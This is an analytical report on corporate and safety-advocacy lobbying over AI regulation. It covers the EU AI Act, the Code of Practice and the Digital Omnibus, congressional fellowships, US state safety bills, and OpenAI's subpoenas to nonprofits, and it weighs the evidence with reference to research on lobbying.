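The final compromise, reached in December after 36 hours of talks, was weaker than the Parliament's text and stricter than the three governments had wanted. Transparency rules apply to all general-purpose models, and developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must also assess and reduce systemic risks. That threshold is a tenth of New York's, so the EU law covers more models. Developers don't have to hire outside auditors, which matches Microsoft's request. But negotiators kept a special tier for advanced models, which Google had asked them to reject.

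Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the start-ups and large technology companies "successfully captured" the process, and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". But *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gasiola, 2025) explains that the duties are binding, so the campaign for self-regulation failed in its main aim. Lobbying very probably reinforced the French and German positions. Its effect on the compromise is harder to judge, because both governments had industrial reasons to want the same thing.

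There is even less evidence that Mistral was secretly working for Microsoft. The suspicion arose in February 2024, when the two companies announced a partnership, including a €15 million investment by Microsoft. People involved in the talks had noticed that the large companies lobbied less towards the end, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to investigate whether Mistral had been a front. Microsoft could have lobbied less simply because it saw that Mistral was already making its case. Proving that Microsoft secretly directed Mistral would require evidence that the two had an arrangement during the negotiations.

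### The Code of Practice

The Act sets duties for general-purpose models but left the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 organisations and individuals, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, used lobbying papers and interviews with participants to find out who had the most access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Nearly half of the organisations on the reported invitation list were American companies. About 350 other organisations could attend only larger meetings, where they submitted written questions in advance and could not speak freely. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own,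 after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible.

Google complained that the other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. They did heavily outnumber developers, but they didn't have greater access. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be a compromise, since the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society at all. Experts also have good reason to ask developers whether a test is feasible, but that doesn't explain why nobody sent the other organisations the workshops' minutes, according to participants.

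The most specific match concerns discrimination. The second draft listed "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that developers must check for. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to make this check optional, and the third draft did so. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated, which is likely, but they could have copied from a trade association.

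The request could plausibly have caused this change, because it was specific and the experts changed the text soon afterwards. But they may have agreed with the companies' legal argument that the draft went beyond the Act. Developers also had unusual leverage, because the code was voluntary and would have been useless if none of them signed it. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes a civil society participant who thought officials were trying to give companies "enough to get them to sign".

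The third draft also weakened copyright duties, mostly by replacing firm obligations with "reasonable efforts". A participant from an AI governance nonprofit said that companies had resisted outside evaluation and risk mitigation, but far less than they resisted the copyright rules. The second draft's mandatory list included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't report that the third draft removed them. Its findings are therefore better evidence of influence over rules on discrimination and copyright than over rules on catastrophic risk.

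The investigation also questioned the role of the three consultancies that supported the drafting. Wavestone was a Microsoft partner, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had several of the largest technology companies as paying members. Insiders said the consultants organised meetings and summarised comments. That gave them a chance to influence the text, but there is no evidence that they did. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two groups behind the investigation prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman.

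The US government also pressured the Commission with a letter against the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months late. CCIA still called it a "disproportionate burden".

### The Digital Omnibus

When the Code came out, the Commission was refusing to delay the Act, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Four months later, the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU laws on AI and data.

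In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026) compared parts of the package with companies' published statements and lobbying papers. Of the eight changes it examined, seven closely matched what technology companies wanted, according to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026). The investigators attributed the eighth, on automated decisions, mainly to insurers.

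This method is good at finding requests that succeeded, but it starts from the Commission's changes and looks for matching demands. So many companies and associations submitted comments that almost any change to reduce regulation would match somebody's request. The investigators also compared the demands with the November 2025 proposal, which legislators amended before adopting the AI part in June 2026.

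| Request | Adopted law |
|---|---|
| DigitalEurope, a trade association: delay high-risk duties until at least 12 months after technical standards are available | Delayed from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Google: let developers use sensitive personal data to correct bias in all AI systems and general-purpose models | Allowed for systems outside the high-risk category too, but only where "strictly necessary"; the proposal had said "necessary" |
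| Meta: pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act | Refused: duties for general-purpose models kept their original timetable |

The dates come from National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the condition on sensitive data from Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The Omnibus also gave the EU's AI Office new powers to carry out inspections and impose penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. So it did little to weaken the rules for frontier models, though the delay affects some other safety rules, such as those for AI in critical infrastructure.

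Companies got much of the delay they had requested, but late technical standards and slow national authorities could also explain it. Mondaq's *The AI Digital Omnibus* lists both among the Act's problems, and member states as well as companies worried about them (Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The Act is difficult to enforce without agreed standards for complying with it.

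Industry helps write those standards, though. Only 9% of the responsible committee's members came from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). Companies could therefore have gained from a delay they had helped cause, but nobody has shown that they deliberately slowed the work.

European leaders had also become more worried about competitiveness, especially after a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, connects the Omnibus's language of "simplification" to that report, but thinks the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the Act still demands too much. According to the German-language article *Digitaler Omnibus*, a Commission spokesman denied that the industry had shaped the package and said that civil society, small firms and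 academics had equal opportunities to contribute.

The digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million, and its number of lobbyists from 699 to 890, according to El País' *Cómo las tecnológicas interfieren en política* (2026). These figures come from the register and cover all digital policy. Dagens PS, citing a Financial Times count, reported that Google had 302 meetings with senior Commission officials and MEPs after the June 2024 election, including 22 about the Omnibus. But the number of meetings is evidently a poor guide to influence, since the environmental groups WWF and Transport & Environment had more than 400 each and largely failed to stop the EU from weakening environmental rules.

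Lobbying probably made the delay more likely, but the late standards might have caused one anyway. Internal papers from July to November 2025 could show why the Commission changed its position.

The AI part of the Omnibus is now law. Its ban on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December. The changes to data protection law are in a separate proposal that legislators had not settled by late October. At that time, *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) reported that Germany and Ireland were supporting the technology companies' campaign for these changes.

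## Testing the reverse claim: a campaign for AI safety regulation

Opponents of AI safety regulation say that the organised campaign is the one supporting it, and that a few wealthy donors and a company that stands to gain have paid for much of the demand for new rules. Like the claim about industry, this claim needs evidence of shared money, planning or direction, and separate evidence that the campaign changed what officials did.

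### Fellows in congressional offices

Politico's October 2023 investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, is the main source for the claim. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

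Some of the fellows worked for senators who were writing AI bills. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing government licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

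Fellows get better access than most lobbyists. They work inside a congressional office for months, and Open Philanthropy's website said that they would help to draft legislation. By comparison, the congressional aides who went to Austin in 2026 spent three days with technology companies.

There is much less evidence that the foundation told fellows what to do. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff. Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Commerce Committee said the fellow there had mostly worked on a semiconductor and research law. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the senator's fellow was helping with the licensing plan. These offices had reason to play down the fellows' role, but nobody has identified a clause that a fellow wrote at the foundation's request.

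Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the foundation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

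Both men also pointed out that other organisations, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, pay for congressional fellows. A 1970 law allows this. Outside salaries are therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, though probably few of the other funders had such a clear view of what AI law should do.

The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* gives later figures. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Moskovitz and Tuna, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had taken fellows too. One Republican who hosted a fellow, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, later introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips.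 His office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. Many Republicans want to keep such chips from China, so Banks could easily have proposed it without a fellow's help. A source close to Horizon said the fellows disagreed about export controls, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

A foundation paid the fellows, not an AI company, so Tim Stretton of POGO went too far when he told Politico that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". But the foundation did have ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Levine replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that the board member held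 no financial interest. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy. That removes most of the personal profit motive, but his foundations would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

### Did catastrophic risk crowd out other concerns?

The critics whom Politico interviewed were mostly worried about where legislators would direct their attention. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought that a focus on existential danger would steer them away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said that Congress tends to get "one shot" at a technology issue before it loses interest. If he is right, working on engineered pandemics would leave Congress less time for problems such as discriminatory hiring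 software. RAND, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, answered that analysts can study both kinds of problem.

Congress's record since then gives the critics little support. It has created no licences for AI and passed no broad law on catastrophic risk. It did pass the Take It Down Act of 2025, which addresses sexual deepfakes, a harm that already had many victims. Congress might have done more about bias or privacy if nobody had mentioned extinction, but it had failed to pass a general privacy law for many years before anyone in Washington was discussing it.

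The most specific evidence of a private campaign is an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, sent in April 2023 to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of organisations founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. The email included a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for research on AI risk and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. A RAND spokesman said the plan was confidential because it was unfinished, and that funders could not influence RAND's conclusions.

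Sending a private plan to 40 staffers is lobbying in the ordinary sense, whether or not anyone had to register. Anthropic did much the same with its draft bill in 2026. But the email doesn't show that Open Philanthropy asked for the plan, and Congress never adopted it.

RAND seems to have had more success with the Biden administration. The Washington Examiner reported that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week. At the end of that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Matheny had a reason to exaggerate RAND's importance to his own staff, but he was speaking privately and about a particular decision, so his remark is good evidence that a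 think tank that received Open Philanthropy money influenced federal AI policy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Encode and the Secure AI Project

By 2026 much of the advocacy for AI safety regulation had moved to the states. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) used lobbying records to follow two nonprofits, Encode and the Secure AI Project, in Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. All three have Republican legislatures, and Republicans in each had introduced a bill that would require AI companies to publish safety plans.

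| State | What the two groups did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Nebraska | Hired the same law firm to lobby, within days of each other, in early January; spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March, not counting staff time | A Republican introduced the bill on 15 January |
| Utah | Registered lobbyists in the preceding months; Encode gave $10,000 to Representative Doug Fiefia's campaign in January, and used a poll it had commissioned in a mass texting campaign | Fiefia introduced his bill days after the donation |
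| Tennessee | Registered lobbyists, apparently with one law firm; set up a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety, which promotes another commissioned poll | Two Republicans introduced a bill |

The law firm that Encode and the Secure AI Project share is better evidence of coordination than the lobbyist IBM and Andreessen Horowitz share. Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the firm in Nebraska at almost the same time and wanted the same bill. They also run Tennesseans for AI Safety together. They were therefore running a coordinated campaign, as the newspaper said.

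The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. Legislatures in these states begin their sessions in January, and Nebraska accepts nearly all new bills in the first ten days, so lobbyists and bills tend to arrive at the same time. Fiefia used to work at Google, which could explain his interest in AI without Encode's donation. A donation just before a friendly bill can still look like a reward, and critics of Leading the Future would say so if that group had made one. But Fiefia kept his bill even when the White House opposed it, so it is hard to believe that $10,000 bought his support.

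The newspaper also found the Utah and Nebraska bills "strikingly similar", because both require public safety plans and penalise companies that don't produce them. California's SB 53 does that too, and anyone could have copied it. Encode worked on SB 53 and may well have supplied wording, but the newspaper quotes nothing from the two bills as distinctive as the phrase "simulated innuendos" in the chatbot bills that Google supported.

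Donors are the least transparent part of the operation. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that Omidyar's philanthropies provided most of its money, and more recent tax filings show grants from funders linked to him and to major Democratic donors. The Secure AI Project doesn't name its donors. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director worked there too. Moskovitz is therefore a reasonable guess as a funder, though work histories are weak evidence of who funds an organisation now.

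Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, said the group was nonpartisan and worked with policymakers in both parties. The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators from both parties, and that many had approached it first because voters want "responsible guardrails". Commissioned polls are poor evidence of what voters want, as the two contradictory polls on SB 1047 showed. But support for Republican sponsors makes "links to the Left" a poor explanation of the bills. A better question is whether Tennesseans for AI Safety, which has a local name but is run by two organisations from Washington and San Francisco, is a front group. It would be one if it hid those organisations, but the newspaper gives no evidence either way.

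### Do safety rules serve the large companies?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state laws that hurt start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that SB 53, which the company had endorsed, spared firms with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them.

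The theory behind Sacks's accusation is what economists call "bootleggers and Baptists", after the American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers profited from them. The theory doesn't require anyone to be insincere. The R Street Institute casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, but the comparison also requires a bootlegger, a company that gains from the rule.

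Licensing in 2023 was the best candidate for such a rule. Raji told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the few companies that could cope with it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking Congress to require licences at the time, but Anthropic, the other supposed beneficiary, was not. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that licensing "looks like picking winners". Levine argued that rules for frontier models would help start-ups, because only companies with vast resources would have to follow them. Whether they would depends on how the rules are designed. A licence that every developer needs would keep newcomers out, whereas a duty that begins at $500 million in revenue falls mostly on established companies.

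The frontier laws that states have passed are of the second type, so they are a poor tool for stopping start-ups. They probably aren't much of a burden on large companies either. SB 53's largest penalty, $1 million per violation, is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and much less for OpenAI or Google. The companies most likely to lose out are large developers that had no published safety framework and those about to grow past the threshold. Anthropic already had a framework, so it gained a small advantage from a law that required little change from it and made some competitors catch up.

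The companies' behaviour also counts against the idea that they designed safety rules to protect themselves. Meta, Google and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, and even Anthropic never fully endorsed it. If these bills had protected the largest companies from competition, those companies should have supported them. Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the state bills, since legislators such as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores wrote them with help from safety groups.

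His accusation is somewhat stronger now than when he made it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both supported mandatory audits in Illinois, and Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have made it harder for the government to suspend a model. Large companies seem to have moved from resisting safety laws to shaping them, as Stigler's theory predicts. A researcher could test the effect on competition by checking whether companies just below $500 million in revenue delay new models or avoid growing past that threshold.

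Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make almost the opposite accusation. They argue that companies use safety work to avoid binding rules. The argument builds on a distinction that the legal scholar Tim Wu drew in 2003 between two ways for a company to reduce what the law costs it. It can avoid the law, for example by redesigning a product so that a rule no longer applies, or it can change the law, usually by lobbying. Yew and Judge think that technical safety practices can also change the law, and describe three ways:

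- **Evaluations.** Companies promise to add safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They present the tests as rigorous enough to rely on, but also say that the science is too young for strict legislation. In 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that this "nascency" was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".
- **Open release.** Companies link openly published models with innovation and then ask for exemptions. Google asked for one from the EU AI Act and largely got it, and the AI Alliance sought exceptions in SB 1047.
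- **Alignment techniques.** Companies emphasise methods in which AI systems supervise each other. This draws attention away from the human workers behind the systems, and from the question of who is liable for them.

Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire can't cross it. They say only that the safety work can have this second effect, not that it is useless.

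The companies did make these arguments in their statements, but Yew and Judge don't show a legislator giving up a binding rule because a company had a voluntary one. SB 53 partly fits their theory, since it lets each company write its own safety framework. But it also requires companies to publish a framework, with fines if they don't, which a company wouldn't want if its aim were to keep everything voluntary.

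Sacks thinks talk of safety produces too many binding rules, while Yew and Judge think it produces too few. These views can't both be right about the same law. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were closer to Yew and Judge, since they mostly feared that industry influence would leave regulation weak or absent.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI accused a competitor in court of being behind its critics. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs xAI, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. In that case, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits in 2025. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists Encode, the Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation and the Future of Life Institute among them.

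*OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reproduces in full the nine requests in the subpoena to Encode. Six mentioned Musk by name, asking, for example, about any gifts from him or any role he had in founding the group. Two others were much broader, one asking for the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts, and the other for every document about OpenAI's governance. The seventh request, which was the most controversial, sought everything Encode had on SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI", and mentioned Musk only as an example of what this might include. Another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to answer a similar request about SB 1047.

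Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was involved. He called subpoenas routine and said that asking for "all" documents was standard language, which lawyers then narrow by negotiation. OpenAI's attorney Ann O'Leary said that the groups continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

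Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, thought the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics. A sheriff's deputy had served him at home during dinner, while the legislature was still debating SB 53. He said that Encode had never spoken to Musk or taken his money, and he waited until Governor Newsom had signed the bill to tell the story. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project received two 15-page subpoenas. He said he would gladly have answered a question about Musk, but that OpenAI's demand amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had talked to about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that OpenAI directly demanded those communications, but OpenAI had asked for every document on the subject, which included them.

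OpenAI had some grounds for asking about Musk. He gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and Encode had joined his case voluntarily. Kwon called the Midas Project "suddenly newly formed" after Musk sued. Johnston replied that it was 19 months old, Landymore reports in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. That would date it to about March 2024, within weeks of Musk's first lawsuit, so Kwon was roughly right about the timing. But the timing is weak evidence that Musk was behind the group, and its tax return showed an income below $75,000, too little to suggest that it was a billionaire's front.

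None of this explains the request about SB 53. Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's structure, and Encode's lobbying for a transparency law had no obvious bearing on the case. OpenAI could have learned from the documents how its opponents worked and whom they talked to. Kwon said that OpenAI "did not oppose SB53" and had only suggested ways to harmonise it with other standards. His statement is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter asking Newsom for a safe harbour from the state's rules.

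The subpoenas have produced little public evidence, and nobody has published proof that Musk funded Encode or the Midas Project. Encode objected to the requests, and Calvin says OpenAI never answered the objection. Kwon said that Encode's lawyers denied having some of the material and refused to hand over the rest, and that the time for gathering evidence had ended. In August 2025, a judge who had allowed OpenAI to look into Musk's takeover efforts said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. OpenAI has continued to pursue Musk himself, and in April 2026 it asked two state attorneys general to investigate his conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

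The harm to the nonprofits is better documented than OpenAI's motive. Encode, which had three staff, found lawyers who worked for free, and Calvin estimated that this saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Insurers refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one gave the dispute as its reason. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests suit a fight between giant companies but are "really oppressive" for small nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Whatever OpenAI intended, small groups now have a concrete reason to hesitate before lobbying against it.

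### Who pays the investigators

OpenAI's question about funding is fair to ask of people who investigate AI companies, because several get money from donors on the safety side. The news site Transformer, which did much of the reporting on the chatbot bills and Leading the Future, belongs to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient Giving helps fund. Johnston's Midas Project publishes Model Republic and campaigns against some of the companies it covers. Public Citizen and Corporate Europe Observatory say they take no corporate money, but both campaign for tighter rules on business. On the other side, the conservative billionaire Philip Anschutz owns the Washington Examiner.

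A funder's interest in a finding is a reason to check it rather than reject it. Leading the Future confirmed that one of its vendors had used Acutus, and that would be true even if Moskovitz had paid for Johnston's article. The Washington Examiner's account of Nebraska relies on public lobbying records. More caution is warranted for findings that depend on an investigator's judgment, such as Johnston's view that a third of Acutus's articles read like advocacy, or the Examiner's decision to describe a Republican's bill by its links to the Left.

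Funding has a larger effect on which subjects people investigate. Transformer, the Midas Project, Public Citizen and Corporate Europe Observatory have spent years looking for misconduct by technology companies. Far fewer people have looked for misconduct by safety groups. So the list of hidden sponsors and fake accounts may be longer on the industry's side partly because people have searched harder there.

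### How the two sides compare

The safety side is not one organisation, and the evidence of coordination varies a good deal between its parts.

| Part of the safety side | Best evidence | Degree of coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that signed letters against preemption | Public lists of signatories | Open coalition |
| Horizon, RAND and other grant recipients | Large grants from one foundation, overlapping staff and boards | Shared funder and staff |
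| Encode and the Secure AI Project | One law firm for the same bill, a jointly run group in Tennessee | Joint campaign |
| Public First's super PACs and nonprofit | The same two leaders | Common direction within one network |
| All of these together | None | No common direction shown |

Much the same could be said of industry, where Leading the Future has common direction but the wider group of companies doesn't. The safety side does depend more on a single donor. Raji told Politico that Open Philanthropy's network was "much more coordinated" than the civil rights groups she sympathised with. She was describing a rival for legislators' attention, but the grants support her claim.

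It is harder to say which side has more money. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) compares the fellowships with the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The fellowships cost far less, but they were only part of Open Philanthropy's spending. Politico listed grants to Horizon, RAND, the Center for AI Safety and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that total about $120 million over roughly five years, or $24 million a year. Most of that paid for research, some of it on subjects other than AI, while the companies' $69 million also covered lobbying on other issues, such as tax and antitrust. Companies fund think tanks too. Industry clearly spends far more on registered lobbying, but the safety side has been a serious competitor in policy research, and Public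 First roughly matched Leading the Future in the 2026 elections.

Neither side is very open about its funding. Moskovitz's foundation announces most of its grants, and the largest donors to Leading the Future's super PACs are publicly known, but the Secure AI Project, Public First Action and Build American AI keep most of their donors private. No safety group has been caught inventing journalists or posing as its own opponents, as vendors for Leading the Future's network did.

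The clearest difference is in material interest. A company that opposes an audit requirement saves money if the requirement fails. Most donors to safety groups gain nothing comparable when a bill passes, although jobs at the groups depend on continued concern about AI risk. Anthropic's wealth could narrow this difference. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that donations from the company's staff may become the main source of income for the organisations that are supposed to watch it. The post cites a pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth, though its source is an AI-written summary of a news article. It also expected a stock market listing to turn more of the staff's paper wealth into money they could donate. So far the groups have still been willing to criticise the company, and Calvin was among the first to attack its draft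 bill.

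## Deciding whether the influence distorts legislation

Critics of the industry give four reasons to think its lobbying distorts AI law. Companies have more money than their opponents, legislators depend on them for technical knowledge, they sometimes hide that they paid for a message, and the resulting laws are weaker than the public says it wants. Those who disagree reply that everyone has a right to petition the government and that lobbyists supply information legislators need. They add that AI companies fight each other, that many critics of safety bills have nothing to gain, and that several of the bills passed anyway. Most of these points are at least partly true, and research on lobbying in general gives some idea of how much they matter.

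### What money buys

Lobbying resources are unequal. Businesses and their trade groups account for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairs in Public Citizen's count, and state legislators can feel even more outnumbered than members of Congress. AP reported that 166 of Vermont's 482 registered lobbyists weighed in on a data privacy bill by Representative Monique Priestley, which the governor later vetoed. Priestley, who has a separate full-time job, described facing "an army of full-time lobbyists". Some of the 166 may have supported her bill.

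It is less clear that the richer side usually wins. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, thought earlier research relied too much on dramatic cases. They drew a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the rates paid to social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, grouped the participants into 214 sides by the outcome they wanted, and followed every issue for about four years.

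An organisation's money, staff and membership had almost no relationship with whether it got what it wanted. None of the correlations reached 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the issues studied, the side with more resources won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. According to a publisher's description of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy at all.

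These results don't show that money is useless. Lobbyists spend more when they expect a hard fight, so heavy spending often goes with difficult causes. Rich and poor groups also work together. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually fought over prices, once lobbied jointly for funding to buy AIDS drugs, with each company paying $5,000 and each activist group $500. Since allies win or lose together, a study of this kind can't easily detect what the richer ally's money contributed. Existing policy may also reflect battles that wealthy groups won long ago. A review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that money gets an issue onto the agenda even though it may not bring victory, and that the problems of poor people hardly appear there. AI safety has wealthy donors, so it has avoided this problem.

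One of the best predictors of success was whether a side was defending existing policy, and this probably applies to AI too. Companies that want no federal safety law are defending the status quo in Congress, and no such law has passed. When many of the same companies asked Congress to override state laws, they were seeking change, and they failed twice in 2025. The lack of a federal safety law is therefore weak evidence of the industry's power, since inaction is the usual result in Congress. ABC News reported in 2024 that legislators and lobbyists nonetheless cited Congress's inaction on AI as a sign that the industry's campaign had worked.

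In the study, support from committee chairs and department-level officials helped a side on most measures of success, but support from the White House or party leaders had no consistent effect, partly because both sides often had some. High-level support was similarly split in the fight over preemption, with the White House on one side and many Republican governors on the other.

Money seems to buy access. Kalla and Broockman tested this in the summer of 2013 for *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, working with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House offices to request meetings for local members, all of whom had given to political campaigns. It told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors, and told the rest only that they were constituents.

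| Most senior person who agreed to meet | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Any senior official | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The top row represents eight of 64 offices compared with three of 127. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Donors were more likely to meet with someone important, but no more likely to get a meeting of some kind. The experiment also provides very little evidence about whether access changes laws. Nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and the bill never came to a vote.

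Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran a similar experiment in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, using public records requests in five states, but found no evidence that US municipalities favoured donors. The two findings are compatible because the law requires municipalities to release records, whereas senior officials can choose whom to meet.

CREDO's members were ordinary donors, and the email didn't claim that they had given to the member they wanted to see. Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, who have given millions, can presumably get meetings at least as easily, as can Anthropic employees who donate to the safety side. Groups with little to give to either party are likely to be at a disadvantage.

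Access may matter most with legislators who already agree. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, took up the old puzzle of why lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, who don't need persuading. Their theory is that legislators care about more subjects than they have the time and staff to work on, so a lobbyist who gives a friendly legislator research, political intelligence and labour lets her do more on the lobbyist's issue, even though her opinions stay the same.

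Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes persuade people too. Their theory explains things that vote-buying can't, such as why think tanks get good access without donating to anyone. It would also explain why contributions are often tiny. They cite Stratmann's finding that farm groups that apparently bought votes on a 1985 bill had raised their contributions by only $180.

Much of the influence on AI law fits Hall and Deardorff's theory. Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyist helped coordinate three Republicans who already wanted preemption. On the other side, safety groups helped Scott Wiener and Alex Bores with bills that both men wanted to pass, and the Horizon fellowship supplied congressional offices with staff paid by a foundation. If the theory is right, unequal resources can matter even if nobody is bribed or deceived, because the richer side's allies can write more bills and amendments.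 A researcher who looked only at whether members changed their votes would miss this effect.

### Who explains the technology

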